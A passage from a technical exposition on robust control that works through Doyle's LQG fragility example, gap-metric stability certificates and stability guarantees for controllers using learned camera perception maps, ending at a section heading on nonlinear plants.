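Goel and Bartlett's guarantee needs an estimation error that stays below a fixed size however far the plant moves. An error proportional to the estimate can do far more damage, even when every part of the loop is optimal. Doyle (1978) showed this with a two-state plant in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*. Engineers had recently proved that optimal feedback tolerates large gain errors when the controller measures the whole state, but Doyle's example shows that no such guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

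### Doyle's plant

The example is in continuous time, so the equations give the rate of change $\dot x$, and a loop is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part:

$$\dot x = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}u+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$ and acts equally on both states. The measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost is $q\,(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. Without control, the plant is unstable, with both eigenvalues at 1.

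The feedback problem and the filter problem are mirror images here, so their solutions have the same form. The optimal feedback is $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, and the Kalman filter adds the same correction, $d\,(y-\hat x_1)$, to the rates of both estimates, where

$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now suppose the plant receives $m\,u$ instead of $u$, while the filter still uses $u$ in its model. The factor $m$ is nominally 1. Without noise, the states obey

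$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2-mf\,(\hat x_1+\hat x_2),$$

and their estimates obey

$$\dot{\hat x}_1=\hat x_1+\hat x_2+d\,(x_1-\hat x_1),\qquad \dot{\hat x}_2=\hat x_2-f\,(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)+d\,(x_1-\hat x_1).$$

The eigenvalues of this loop are the roots of

$$s^4+(d+f-4)s^3+(df-2d-2f+6)s^2+\big(d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big)s+1+(1-m)df.$$

Only the last two coefficients contain $m$. A polynomial whose roots all have negative real parts is a product of factors $s+a$ and $s^2+bs+c$ with positive $a$, $b$ and $c$, so its own coefficients must be positive too. Two conditions follow:

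$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q=\sigma=60$, both gains equal 10, and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for stability. The full Routh–Hurwitz criterion for a fourth-degree polynomial raises the lower limit to 0.93 and leaves the upper limit at 1.01. As $q$ and $\sigma$ both grow, both limits approach 1.

### Why one per cent is enough

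Holding the state still at $x_1=1$ takes $x_2=-1$ and a constant action of 1. With both gains at 10 and the observation held at 1, the filter settles at $\hat x=(100/101,\,-110/101)$, and the feedback produces an action of $100/101$, or about 0.99. The state falls back towards zero only because of this 1% shortfall. A factor of $m=1.01$ removes the shortfall, and a larger one drives the state away. If the controller measured both states exactly, its action at $(1,-1)$ would be zero.

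The controller acts on the sum $\hat x_1+\hat x_2$, which in this situation is $-10/101$, a small difference between two numbers about ten times its size. An error in only one estimate is therefore worse than an error that scales both. If $\hat x_1$ is more than 0.1% too small and $\hat x_2$ is correct, the loop is unstable.

The plant responds the same way whether the factor $m$ comes from the actuator or from the estimator. Passing $m\hat x$ to the controller, while the filter's recursion continues with the unscaled $\hat x$, gives exactly the four equations above. This could happen if an engineer trained a network to reproduce the filter's estimates from past observations alone and its output was 1.1% too large. On any recording, the network would account for more than 99.98% of the variation in the filter's estimates. In the loop, the state would diverge, but it would double only about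 every 130 time units, so a short trial would probably not reveal the divergence. With an error of 10%, the state would double about every four time units.

The loop also amplifies a constant offset. If the controller's copy of $\hat x_1$ is always 0.01 too high, $x_1$ settles 10.1 away from zero, so the amplification factor is at least 1,010.

The effect of the error depends on which action the filter receives. If the filter's recursion uses the action that the plant actually gets, $-mf(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, instead of the unscaled one, the action cancels from the equation for the estimation error, as in the separation principle. The loop is then stable for every $m$ above $2/f=0.2$, so the same 1.1% error does not destabilise it.

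### The margins that exact measurement guarantees

Engineers usually measure this tolerance by cutting the loop at the plant's input, injecting a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ and recording what returns to the cut. The complex number $L(j\omega)$ gives the wave's change in size and phase, with the sign chosen so that $L=-1$ means the wave returns unchanged and sustains itself. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra phase shift that the loop tolerates at a frequency where the wave returns at its original size.

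For LQR, the optimal feedback from an exactly measured state, $|1+L(j\omega)|\ge 1$ at every frequency. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives this from an identity due to Kalman. On the complex plane, $L$ therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around $-1$, and both margins follow by geometry:

- The circle covers the real axis from $-2$ to 0. A crossing at $-2$ or beyond reaches $-1$ only if the gain falls to one half or less, and a crossing to the right of zero never reaches it. The gain can thus vary from one half to infinity.
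- A point at distance 1 from the origin and at least 1 from $-1$ lies at least 60 degrees away from $-1$, since the three points form an equilateral triangle in the closest case. The phase can therefore shift by up to 60 degrees.

In Doyle's loop with both gains at 10, $1+L(0)=1/101$. Inserting the best possible filter reduces the distance between $L(0)$ and $-1$ by a factor of about 100.

The guarantee also depends on continuous time, whereas digital controllers act in steps. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, LQR with exact measurement tolerates a gain increase of less than $2\sqrt\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the weight on the action. Even without a filter, this margin shrinks to zero as the weight does.

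### Alike on a recording, opposite in the loop

Doyle's example is one case of a general problem with comparing systems outside the loop. Take two plants described by their transfer functions, which give the response to each frequency when $s=j\omega$:

$$P_1=\frac{100}{s+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}.$$

The second plant has the same dynamics with two short lags added. After a sudden unit input, both outputs rise to 100 and never differ by more than 5. Under unit feedback, the controller sets the input to the reference minus the output. The first loop is then stable, with its only eigenvalue at $-101$, but the second is unstable because the lags delay the correction until it reinforces the error. Reducing the controller's gain from 1 to any value below 0.84 would stabilise both plants.

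Plants that behave very differently in open loop can also behave almost identically under feedback. Given a unit step input, the output of $100/(s+1)$ settles at 100, while that of $100/(s-1)$ grows without limit. Under unit feedback, their eigenvalues are $-101$ and $-99$, and their responses are almost the same. This is because the first plant needs the input $(\dot y+y)/100$ to produce an output $y$ and the second needs $(\dot y-y)/100$, so the two inputs differ by only 2% of $y$.

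### A distance built for feedback

This suggests comparing plants by the input-output pairs they allow rather than by their responses to one input. The *gap metric* does this. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) defines it using each plant's graph, the set of all pairs of finite-energy input and output signals that satisfy the plant's equations. The gap is the largest distance from any pair of total energy 1 in either graph to the nearest pair in the other. An unstable plant also has a graph, which contains only the pairs whose input keeps the output energy finite.

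A refinement, the ν-gap or Vinnicombe metric, has a simple formula for plants with one input and one output:

$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2)=\max_\omega\frac{|P_1(j\omega)-P_2(j\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1(j\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2(j\omega)|^2}}.$$

The formula applies only if the two plants meet a condition on zeros in the right half-plane, given in FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*; otherwise the distance is 1 by definition. Both metrics run from 0 to 1. According to the MathWorks documentation, the ν-gap is never larger than the gap, so it can certify more plants. The plants that looked alike in open loop are 0.89 apart, and the ones that looked different are 0.02 apart.

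The distance becomes useful together with a margin for the controller $K$. In a stable loop, this is

$$b_{P,K}=\min_\omega\frac{|1+P(j\omega)K(j\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P(j\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|K(j\omega)|^2}}.$$

If $\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2)<b_{P_1,K}$, then $K$ also stabilises $P_2$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) gives this theorem and also limits how much margin $K$ can lose when $P_2$ replaces $P_1$. If one converts the margins and the distance to angles by taking their arcsines, the margin shrinks by at most the distance between the two plants.

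Unit feedback around $100/(s+1)$ has a margin of 0.71. We therefore know, without simulating the second loop, that it must also stabilise $100/(s-1)$, which is at distance 0.02 from the first plant. The plant with the extra lags is at distance 0.89, which exceeds the margin, so stability is not guaranteed.

Lacking a certificate does not prove instability. A controller gain of 0.5 has a margin of only 0.46 around $100/(s+1)$, far less than the ν-gap of 0.89 to the plant with the lags, yet it stabilises that plant. A small ν-gap does not prove stability either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* stresses that a gap value alone measures how far apart two models are, and that a certificate also needs the margin of the particular controller. In Doyle's loop, a gain error of 1.1% moves the plant by a ν-gap of 0.0055, which would normally count as negligible but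 exceeds the LQG controller's margin of 0.0050.

The plant and controller have interchangeable roles in these formulas, so an engineer can hold the plant fixed and compare two controllers, each consisting of an estimator and its feedback. This is more relevant to replacing a filter than any comparison of estimates on recorded data. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) addresses how to obtain the distance from data. The formulas hold only for linear systems whose equations do not change over time, so they do not cover neural networks, which are nonlinear. For nonlinear systems, *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses a one-directional gap and an incremental version, which compares how differences between signals pass through each system. The distance values also depend on the input and output units, so a value such as 0.1 is meaningful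 only if the engineer has chosen those units sensibly.

### Is the fragility rare?

Many industrial plants now run descendants of LQG, mostly model predictive control, which recomputes an optimal sequence of actions at every step. Users of these controllers seldom mention vanishing stability margins, possibly because sensible weights avoid the problem.

In Doyle's example, the gains $d$ and $f$ are each at least 4, so no choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ keeps the loop stable if $m$ exceeds $1+1/16$, or about 1.06. The example is unusual because the disturbance pushes both states equally. The table gives the stable range of $m$ for a cost weight of $q=1$ when the filter's design instead assumes a disturbance that enters where the action does, through the second state only.

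| Filter design | Stable range of $m$ |
|---|---|
| none, both states measured exactly | 0.47 to infinity |
| disturbance on both states, $\sigma=1$ | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| disturbance on both states, $\sigma=10^6$ | 0.90 to 1.0002 |
| disturbance with the action, $\sigma=1$ | 0.91 to 1.08 |
| disturbance with the action, $\sigma=10^6$ | 0.52 to 6.05 |

A more ordinary disturbance by itself barely improves the margin, as the second and fourth rows show. Designing the filter for a disturbance at the input that is far larger than the real one restores the margin. Doyle suggested this kind of fictitious noise in the 1978 paper. The third row shows that the same exaggeration in the wrong place makes the margin worse.

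The filter in the last row is more robust but less accurate. If the real disturbance enters with the action and has $\sigma=1$, its mean-square error in $x_1$ is about 8.5 times that of the Kalman filter, because its high gain passes on more measurement noise. An engineer who ranked the two filters by offline error would choose the Kalman filter, even though an 8% gain error destabilises its loop.

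Lee and colleagues concede that their version of the example is contrived and has no immediate physical application. They add that similar sensitivity appears more widely in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others. Their stable variant shows that the sensitivity does not require an unstable plant.

They also prove that this fragility makes a controller harder to learn. Any algorithm that computes a linear controller from $N$ recordings, whatever network or training method it uses, has an excess cost over the optimum. In their unstable example, the lower bound on that excess is proportional to $1/(N\sigma^{3/2})$, where $\sigma$ is both the weight on the action and the variance of the sensor noise. If $\sigma$ falls a hundredfold, keeping the bound the same takes a thousand times as many recordings, although the optimal cost itself tends to a constant.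 The bound holds only once $N$ is large enough, and it applies to the average excess over recordings for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood.

Learning without a model does not avoid the fragility. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, discretised Doyle's plant with $q=\sigma=1000$ and searched for a controller by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. To keep the search fast, they calculated the expected cost exactly instead of estimating it from simulations. The best controller had an expected cost 8.3% above the LQG optimum and was nearly as fragile. It tolerated gain factors from 0.963 to 1.011 and a phase shift of 0.33 degrees, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 and 0.07 degrees for LQG.

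They found the same weakness in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which suggests that it isn't limited to artificial plants. The guaranteed range for the LQG controller there extended only to combined changes of gain and phase equivalent to about 0.9%. In 25 training runs, the learned controllers all had nearly optimal costs, but the corresponding limit varied between 1.3% and 31%, so a good cost was a poor guide to the margin.

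Venkataraman and Seiler then multiplied the plant's input during training by a random factor, drawn from a range of up to 40% on either side of 1. As the range grew, the margins widened, but the cost under nominal conditions rose. Adding more random disturbance to the plant in Doyle's example narrowed the margins. Training with disturbances does not prepare a controller for gain errors, because a gain error multiplies the controller's own action, while a disturbance is independent of it.

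The trade-off between accuracy and margin also arises when the estimator learns from images. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a controller that estimates the state using a map and noise statistics learned from a finite set of camera data. They proved that the estimator with the smallest mean-square error under those statistics tends to perform poorly when the real sensor's statistics differ from them. More varied training data made the loop more robust but reduced its accuracy under nominal conditions.

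## Steering a vehicle from camera images

A car that steers by camera needs a learned component, called a *perception map*, to estimate its position from each image. The map is usually accurate for images like those in its training data, but gets worse as the car moves away from where engineers collected that data. Its error has no fixed limit, unlike the gap between Goel and Bartlett's transformer and the Kalman filter. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) proves that a controller can still rely on such a map if the feedback loop does not amplify the map's errors too much.

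### The camera as an imperfect position sensor

The plant is linear and known, and the only unknown is how the camera produces an image $z$ from the state:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + H\,w(t), \qquad z(t) = q(x(t)).$$

An engineer trains a perception map $p$ on images with known states, so that $p(z)$ approximates $Cx$ for an image $z$ taken in state $x$. Here $Cx$ might be the vehicle's position without its velocity. The perception error is $e = p(z) - Cx$. The controller treats $p(z)$ as an ordinary sensor reading. The basic model assumes that the image depends only on the state, so the error does too. This assumption leaves out changes in weather or traffic.

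Three numbers describe the error. At the training points it is at most $R_0$. Away from a training point $x_d$, it changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance, and this slope holds within a radius $r$. If the size of a vector means its largest component, then

$$\|e(x)\| \le R_0 + S\,\|x-x_d\| \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|x-x_d\|\le r.$$

Beyond the radius, the theorem assumes nothing about the error.

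The training data supply $R_0$, but the engineer has to estimate $S$. Dean and colleagues propose collecting extra images on a fine grid around each training point and taking the steepest slope $\hat S$ among them. A steeper slope could hide between grid points, so they add a margin:

$$S \le \hat S\,(1+\varepsilon/\tau) + L\,\varepsilon/\tau.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the spacing of the grid, $\tau$ is a distance from the training point beyond which the steepest slope occurs, and $L$ limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby states. An observed slope of 0.15 with $L = 0.35$ and $\varepsilon = \tau/10$ gives $S \le 0.2$. $L$ cannot be determined from the samples, so its value is an assumption. For a plant with $n$ states, the grid needs roughly $(r/\varepsilon)^n$ images around each training point. With a spacing of a tenth of the radius $r$, that is 100 images for two states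 and 10,000 for four.

### Two bounds that depend on each other

The error bound helps only while the state stays near the training data, which requires the errors to be small. Avoiding this circular argument requires a second inequality that bounds the state's distance from the training data in terms of the error.

Under any linear controller, the state is $x = \Phi_{xw}Hw + \Phi_{xe}e$, where $\Phi_{xe}$ describes how the state responds over time to errors $e$ in the reading. The norm $\phi = \|\Phi_{xe}\|$ is the size of the largest state that errors of size at most one can cause, so it is the factor by which the loop can amplify these errors. For the plant $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$ with the gain $-0.3$, $\phi$ is 3.

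Let $D$ be the largest distance between the state and the training data during a run, $E$ the largest perception error, and $d_0$ the distance that the state would reach with perfect perception. Then

$$D \le d_0 + \phi E, \qquad E \le R_0 + S D.$$

Substituting each inequality into the other gives

$$D \le \frac{d_0 + \phi R_0}{1 - S\phi}, \qquad E \le \frac{S d_0 + R_0}{1 - S\phi},$$

provided that $S\phi < 1$. This is the small-gain condition, with $\phi$ as the loop's factor and $S$ as the perception map's. The bound on $D$ must also stay within the radius $r$, since the slope $S$ means nothing outside it. Rearranged, that requirement is the condition in Dean and colleagues' main theorem:

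$$\phi \le \frac{1 - d_0/r}{S + R_0/r}.$$

The paper's formula for $E$ has $d_0 + R_0$ in the numerator, without the factor $S$. For slopes up to 1, this gives a valid but looser bound. For steeper slopes, the result is too small to follow from the two inequalities.

The inequality for $E$ relies on the state staying within the radius, which the proof still has to establish. This follows by induction over time. Let $D^\star$ be the bound on the distance. At the start no perception error has acted yet, so the distance is at most $d_0$, which is no greater than $D^\star$. Now suppose the distance has been at most $D^\star$ up to some step. Every error so far is then at most $R_0 + SD^\star$. Since an error affects the state only from the next step on, the next distance is at most $d_0 + \phi(R_0 + SD^\star)$, which equals $D^\star$. The state therefore never leaves this neighbourhood of the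 data, which Dean and colleagues call an invariant set.

Suppose that $S = 0.2$, $R_0 = 0.02$, $r = 1$ and $d_0 = 0.1$:

| Response norm $\phi$ | Largest distance from the data | Largest perception error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | no guarantee (the formula gives 1.9, outside the radius) | no guarantee |
| 5 | no bound | no bound |

The limit is $\phi = 0.9/0.22$, or about 4.1. The printed formula would give an error of 0.3 instead of 0.1 in the second row.

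The behaviour in both the second and last rows can occur. Let the only training point be $x = 0$ and the perception error be $e = -0.02 - 0.2x$. With the gain $-0.3$ and a constant push of 0.01 a step, perfect perception would leave the state at 0.1. The imperfect map gives $x(t+1) = 0.96\,x(t) + 0.016$, and the state settles at exactly 0.4. The gain $-0.25$ has a response norm of 5. With a push of 0.005, perfect perception would again leave the state at 0.1, but the imperfect map gives $x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01$. The state grows steadily and reaches the edge of the radius after 100 steps.

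### Choosing a controller for its response norm

The slope $S$ is a property of the perception map, but $\phi$ depends on the controller, so an engineer can design the controller to limit $\phi$. Dean and colleagues do this with *system level synthesis*, which optimises the closed-loop responses directly and then recovers the controller from them. The possible responses of a linear plant are the solutions of a set of linear equations. A limit on $\phi$ is a convex constraint on these responses, so standard solvers can handle the optimisation.

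For a vehicle that follows a sequence of waypoints, the condition becomes

$$\Big(S+\frac{R_0}{r}\Big)\phi + \frac{\Delta}{r}\,\psi + \frac{r_{\text{ref}}}{r} \le 1,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest step between waypoints, $\psi$ measures how strongly the loop turns such steps into tracking error, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance of the path from the training data. A poorer perception map, faster driving and a less familiar route all use up the same allowance. The equations that link the responses also prevent the engineer from making both $\phi$ and $\psi$ arbitrarily small.

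For an unstable plant, $\phi$ has a positive lower bound. No linear controller for $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$ achieves a response norm below 1.2, so for that plant this theorem does not cover a perception map with a slope above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$.

### Why a weaker condition would not be enough

Small-gain arguments often give stricter conditions than necessary. Dean and colleagues proved, however, that the small-gain condition cannot be relaxed for loops in which a constant error has at least as large an effect as any other error of the same size. For each such loop, some error function with slope $1/\phi$ stops the state from returning to its target.

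In the one-number plant, that function is $e = -x/3$, which underestimates the magnitude of the state by a third. With the gain $-0.3$, this gives $x(t+1) = x(t)$, so the state stays at its starting value.

Their example is a *double integrator*, a plant with a position and a velocity in which the action changes the velocity. An LQG controller regulates it using readings of both. The harmful error lowers both readings by the same amount, $1/\phi$ times the position. When the vehicle is standing still to the right of the target, the readings place it too close to the target and show it moving towards the target. Both errors weaken the correction, and their combined effect is enough to stop the vehicle from returning.

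The result concerns the worst error function that the slope allows. A particular perception map may err in a harmless direction, but an engineer who knows only $S$ cannot assume that it does.

### Simulated images

Dean and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a linear perception map located a blurry white circle on a black background in images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the second, they compared two perception maps on dashboard images of 800 by 600 pixels from CARLA, a driving simulator. One was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and the other was a *visual odometry* method that matched each new image to a database of about 200 images with known positions. In both simulations the moving object obeyed a double integrator in each direction, which is much simpler than the dynamics of a real car. In the training runs, a controller with access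 to the exact state steered the object along a reference path.

For all three maps, the error stayed below a line that rises with distance from the nearest training point, as the theorem assumes. The researchers then compared standard controllers, including LQG, with robust controllers designed with the limit on $\phi$, in sets of 200 runs. The standard controllers drifted away from the training data until perception failed, while the robust ones stayed near it. LQG treats the sensor's error as noise of constant strength, so nothing in the design discourages the drift.

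The theorem is about the worst case, but the plots show only the median tracking error and its quartiles, which would hide a failure in one run out of a hundred. The theorem also does not cover the visual odometry results, because visual odometry error can jump when the matching fails, which breaks the slope assumption. The robust controller still showed no resulting failures.

### Average accuracy is not enough

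Machine learning usually measures a perception map by its average error on test images, but the theorem needs an error bound at every state near the data. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) shows why a bound at every state matters with a small example in which the perception map is exact everywhere in an interval except at a single point, yet an unstable plant diverges.

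The example uses the plant $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$ and the gain $-0.3$. The map is exact for $|x| < 1$ except at $x = 0.5$, where it outputs 0. It also outputs 0 for all $|x| \ge 1$, where it has no data. A command first moves the state from 0 to 0.5. A second command adds 0.4, which should take the state to $0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85$. But the map outputs 0 at $x = 0.5$, so the controller makes no correction and the state moves to $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. The map then outputs 0 at every later step, and the state grows by 20% a step.

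A real state would rarely hit a single point, but an error across a narrow band has the same effect. If the map outputs 0 for states between 0.4995 and 0.5005, its average error over the interval from $-1$ to 1 is only 0.00025, yet a path that passes through the band at the wrong moment still diverges.

Resampling the test images does not solve the problem. Dean and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that the bootstrap, a standard resampling method for judging the reliability of a statistic, generally does not estimate a maximum consistently. They add that other measures of rare large errors need billions of samples to support a reliability of 99.999%.

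### What pointwise accuracy costs

Dean and Recht prove that a simple learning method can achieve accuracy at every point, at a price. The method, Nadaraya–Watson regression, estimates the position for a new image by averaging the known positions of similar training images, with more weight on more similar ones. It is the same kind of average that the attention block computes in Goel and Bartlett's filter. For a given image, the error is, with high probability, at most

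$$\gamma L_h + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s}}\sqrt{\log(p^2\sqrt{s}/\delta)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest difference at which two images count as similar, and $L_h$ limits how much the position can change per unit of difference between images. The measured positions in the training data contain noise of size $\sigma$, $s$ is the total weight of the similar training images, $p$ is the number of measured quantities, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the first term but leaves fewer similar images to average out the noise.

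A bound that holds for all states at once requires dense data everywhere in the region, so the researchers drive the plant to random positions spread evenly over a region larger than the one it will later use. During this phase they use a second, noisy position sensor to control the plant and label the images. They also assume that no two positions produce the same image.

With $T$ training images, the excess cost of using the learned map instead of a perfect one is then at most proportional to

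$$\left(\frac{\sigma^4}{T}\right)^{1/(p+4)},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving this bound takes $2^{p+4}$ times as many images, which is 64 times for a position on a plane and 1,024 times for a full position and orientation in space. Halving the uncertainty of an ordinary average takes four times as much data. The formula is an upper bound, so a better method might need fewer images.

A simulated drone learned a perception map from about 2,000 images taken by its downward-facing camera along circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. It then successfully followed an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 metres. When the shorter half-axis was 32 metres, the path left the sampled region, the errors grew, and the drone lost stability. The perception map briefly became accurate again later in the run, but the drone did not regain stability.

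A simulated car failed to follow a path that lay entirely inside the sampled region. A dashboard camera's image depends on the car's heading as well as its position, and the training data covered few headings at each position. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which adds new images to its map while the car drives, kept the car on the same path. The theorem does not cover SLAM, because SLAM's error depends on the history of the run as well as on the state.

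### Keeping a margin from the edge of the safe set

Some tasks only require the state to stay inside a safe set, not to follow a path. Engineers often enforce this with a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller may choose any action that keeps $h$ from falling too fast, meaning that $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ for a chosen increasing function $\alpha$ with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the edge, $h$ cannot fall at all, so the state cannot leave the set.

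The rule assumes that the state is known exactly. For example, a vehicle at position $x$ approaches a wall at position 1, and the action is its speed $u$. With $h = 1 - x$ and $\alpha(h) = h$, the rule limits the speed to $u \le 1 - x$. If the estimated position is always 0.2 too low, the limit becomes $u \le 1.2 - x$, and the vehicle can drive into the wall.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the rule to

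$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,(a + b\,\|u\|) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a known bound on the estimation error for the current image. The constants $a$ and $b$ limit how fast the other terms can change with the state. In the example with the wall, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the speed limit becomes $u \le 1 - \hat x - 0.2$. With the low estimate the vehicle can approach the wall but not pass it, and with an exact estimate it stops 0.2 short. In general $b$ is positive, so a strong action needs a larger margin than a gentle one.

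They also compute the largest error the rule can tolerate at each state before there may be no permissible action left. The tolerance is larger where the action strongly affects $h$, or where the plant moves towards safety by itself. Training data should be densest where the tolerance is smallest. Halving the tolerance requires roughly four times as many training images nearby.

They tested the rule on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, the ordinary rule let the vehicle leave the safe set, and the tightened rule kept it inside. The outcome was the same when a perception map trained on 800 labelled camera images supplied the position and pitch. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the tightened rule allowed for, so the theorem's conditions were not quite met, although the vehicle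 stayed safe.

Unlike the theorem for linear plants, this one covers nonlinear plants, but it assumes the error bound $\epsilon$ rather than proving it. This assumption hides the circularity, because $\epsilon$ must be valid at every state in the safe set, including those with no training data nearby.

### Error bounds from calibration runs

Much recent work replaces worst-case error bounds with statistical ones, usually through *conformal prediction*. An engineer records the largest perception error in each of $N$ calibration runs and sorts these values from smallest to largest. The error throughout a new run drawn from the same distribution stays below the value with rank $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 1,500 runs and a probability of 95%, that is the 1,426th smallest value. The method needs no assumption about slopes or the shape of the error.

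Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, bound the perception error separately in each region of the state space, because the error varies with the state. They then compute all the states that the loop can reach under these bounds, and the real trajectory stays within this set with the chosen probability.

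Mountain Car is a standard problem in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill. In this test, a neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Using separate error bounds for seven regions gave reachable sets with a total width of 4.36 over 90 steps, against 5.51 for the best method with bounds that vary over time. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time for the regional method and 94.2% for the time-varying one. The regional method took 256 hours to compute its bounds, about five times as long as the other.

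Here the calibration data come from closed-loop runs, so the errors already reflect where the controller takes the car. This holds only for the controller that produced the runs, so the engineer has to collect new ones after changing it. The guarantee also assumes known dynamics, a fixed number of steps and starting states from the same distribution as in the calibration runs. Even when every assumption holds, up to 5% of runs may leave the reachable sets.

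Regional bounds also suit robots that follow each other by camera, because the camera's error rises sharply near the edge of its field of view. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combines these bounds with control barrier functions. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which specify for each state a set of outputs that should contain the real output of the perception map. If the loop stays in its safe region for every output in those sets, it also stays there with the real map, provided the map satisfies its contract. The method checks this condition only on data.

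*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the theorem for linear plants. It applies system level synthesis to nonlinear plants by linearising around a planned path and treating the linearisation error as a bounded disturbance. A pretrained image network compresses each camera image into a few numbers, and a polynomial fitted to calibration data bounds the error in these numbers as a function of the state.

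The planner computes a tube around the path that must contain every possible run. The same circular dependence arises here, since a wider tube contains states with larger perception errors, and larger errors widen the tube. The optimisation therefore requires the tube to be wide enough for the errors that occur inside it. Because the error bound varies with the state, the planner can also choose a path where the bound is smaller. In a simulated car park with a nearly opaque patch in the middle of the camera's view, the vehicle drove around the patch with this planner and through it with one that assumed perfect perception.

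Over 750 simulated runs, the car broke a constraint in 1.6% with the planner that modelled perception error, against 6.5% with the planner that assumed perfect perception. The first figure would have been zero if the assumptions had held exactly. The fitted polynomial probably explains these violations, as it covered the true error at only 99% of 500 random test states. With 50 calibration points instead of 500, it covered 91.4%. On a simulated quadrotor, both planners succeeded in every run.

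Leeman and colleagues state that the error bound is most reliable near the calibration data, and recommend recalibrating it for each new environment. They also drove a real wheeled robot through an office using its camera images, and it stayed inside the computed tube in all three runs.

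## Nonlinear plants and estimation errors that die out

In a stable linear loop, a small estimation error moves the state only a little, and the effect of an error that dies out also dies out. The guarantees for Goel and Bartlett's transformer and for Dean and colleagues' perception maps both depend on this. With a nonlinear plant, a loop that returns to its target from every starting state when the estimates are exact can still diverge because of a small estimation error that shrinks to zero.

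### An error that shrinks too slowly

Take a plant with two states in continuous time:

$$\dot x = -x + x^2\,(z+u), \qquad \dot z = -k\,z.$$

A sensor measures $x$ but not $z$. With exact knowledge of $z$, the controller would choose $u=-z$, and $x$ would decay as $e^{-t}$ from any start. In practice it uses an estimate, $u=-\hat z$. Let the estimator simply run a copy of the equation for $z$. If its starting value is wrong by $e_0$, the error is $z-\hat z = e_0e^{-kt}$. The plant cannot influence this error, so it is the same in the loop as on a recording. The loop becomes

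$$\dot x = -x + e_0e^{-kt}\,x^2.$$

For a positive $x$, substituting $v=1/x$ turns this into the linear equation $\dot v = v - e_0e^{-kt}$, whose solution is

$$\frac{1}{x(t)} = e^{t}\left[\frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{e_0}{1+k}\Big(1-e^{-(1+k)t}\Big)\right].$$

The state becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The subtracted term grows towards $e_0/(1+k)$ without ever reaching it, so this happens exactly when $x_0e_0 > 1+k$, at the time

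$$t^\star = -\frac{1}{1+k}\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{1+k}{x_0e_0}\right).$$

Control theorists call this *finite escape*, meaning that the state grows without bound in finite time. With $x_0=10$, $e_0=0.3$ and $k=1$, the product $x_0e_0$ is 3, which exceeds 2, and the state escapes at $t\approx0.55$. By then the error has fallen to 0.17, and it would have continued to zero. From $x_0=6$ with the same initial error, the state rises to 10 and then returns to the target.

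The error never exceeds 0.3, but the plant multiplies it by $x^2$, so no single amplification factor holds for all starting states. The error is harmless near the target. At $x=0.1$ it changes the state's rate of change by at most 0.003, so a trial run there would not reveal the danger at larger $x$.

### Stable loops that tiny disturbances destabilise

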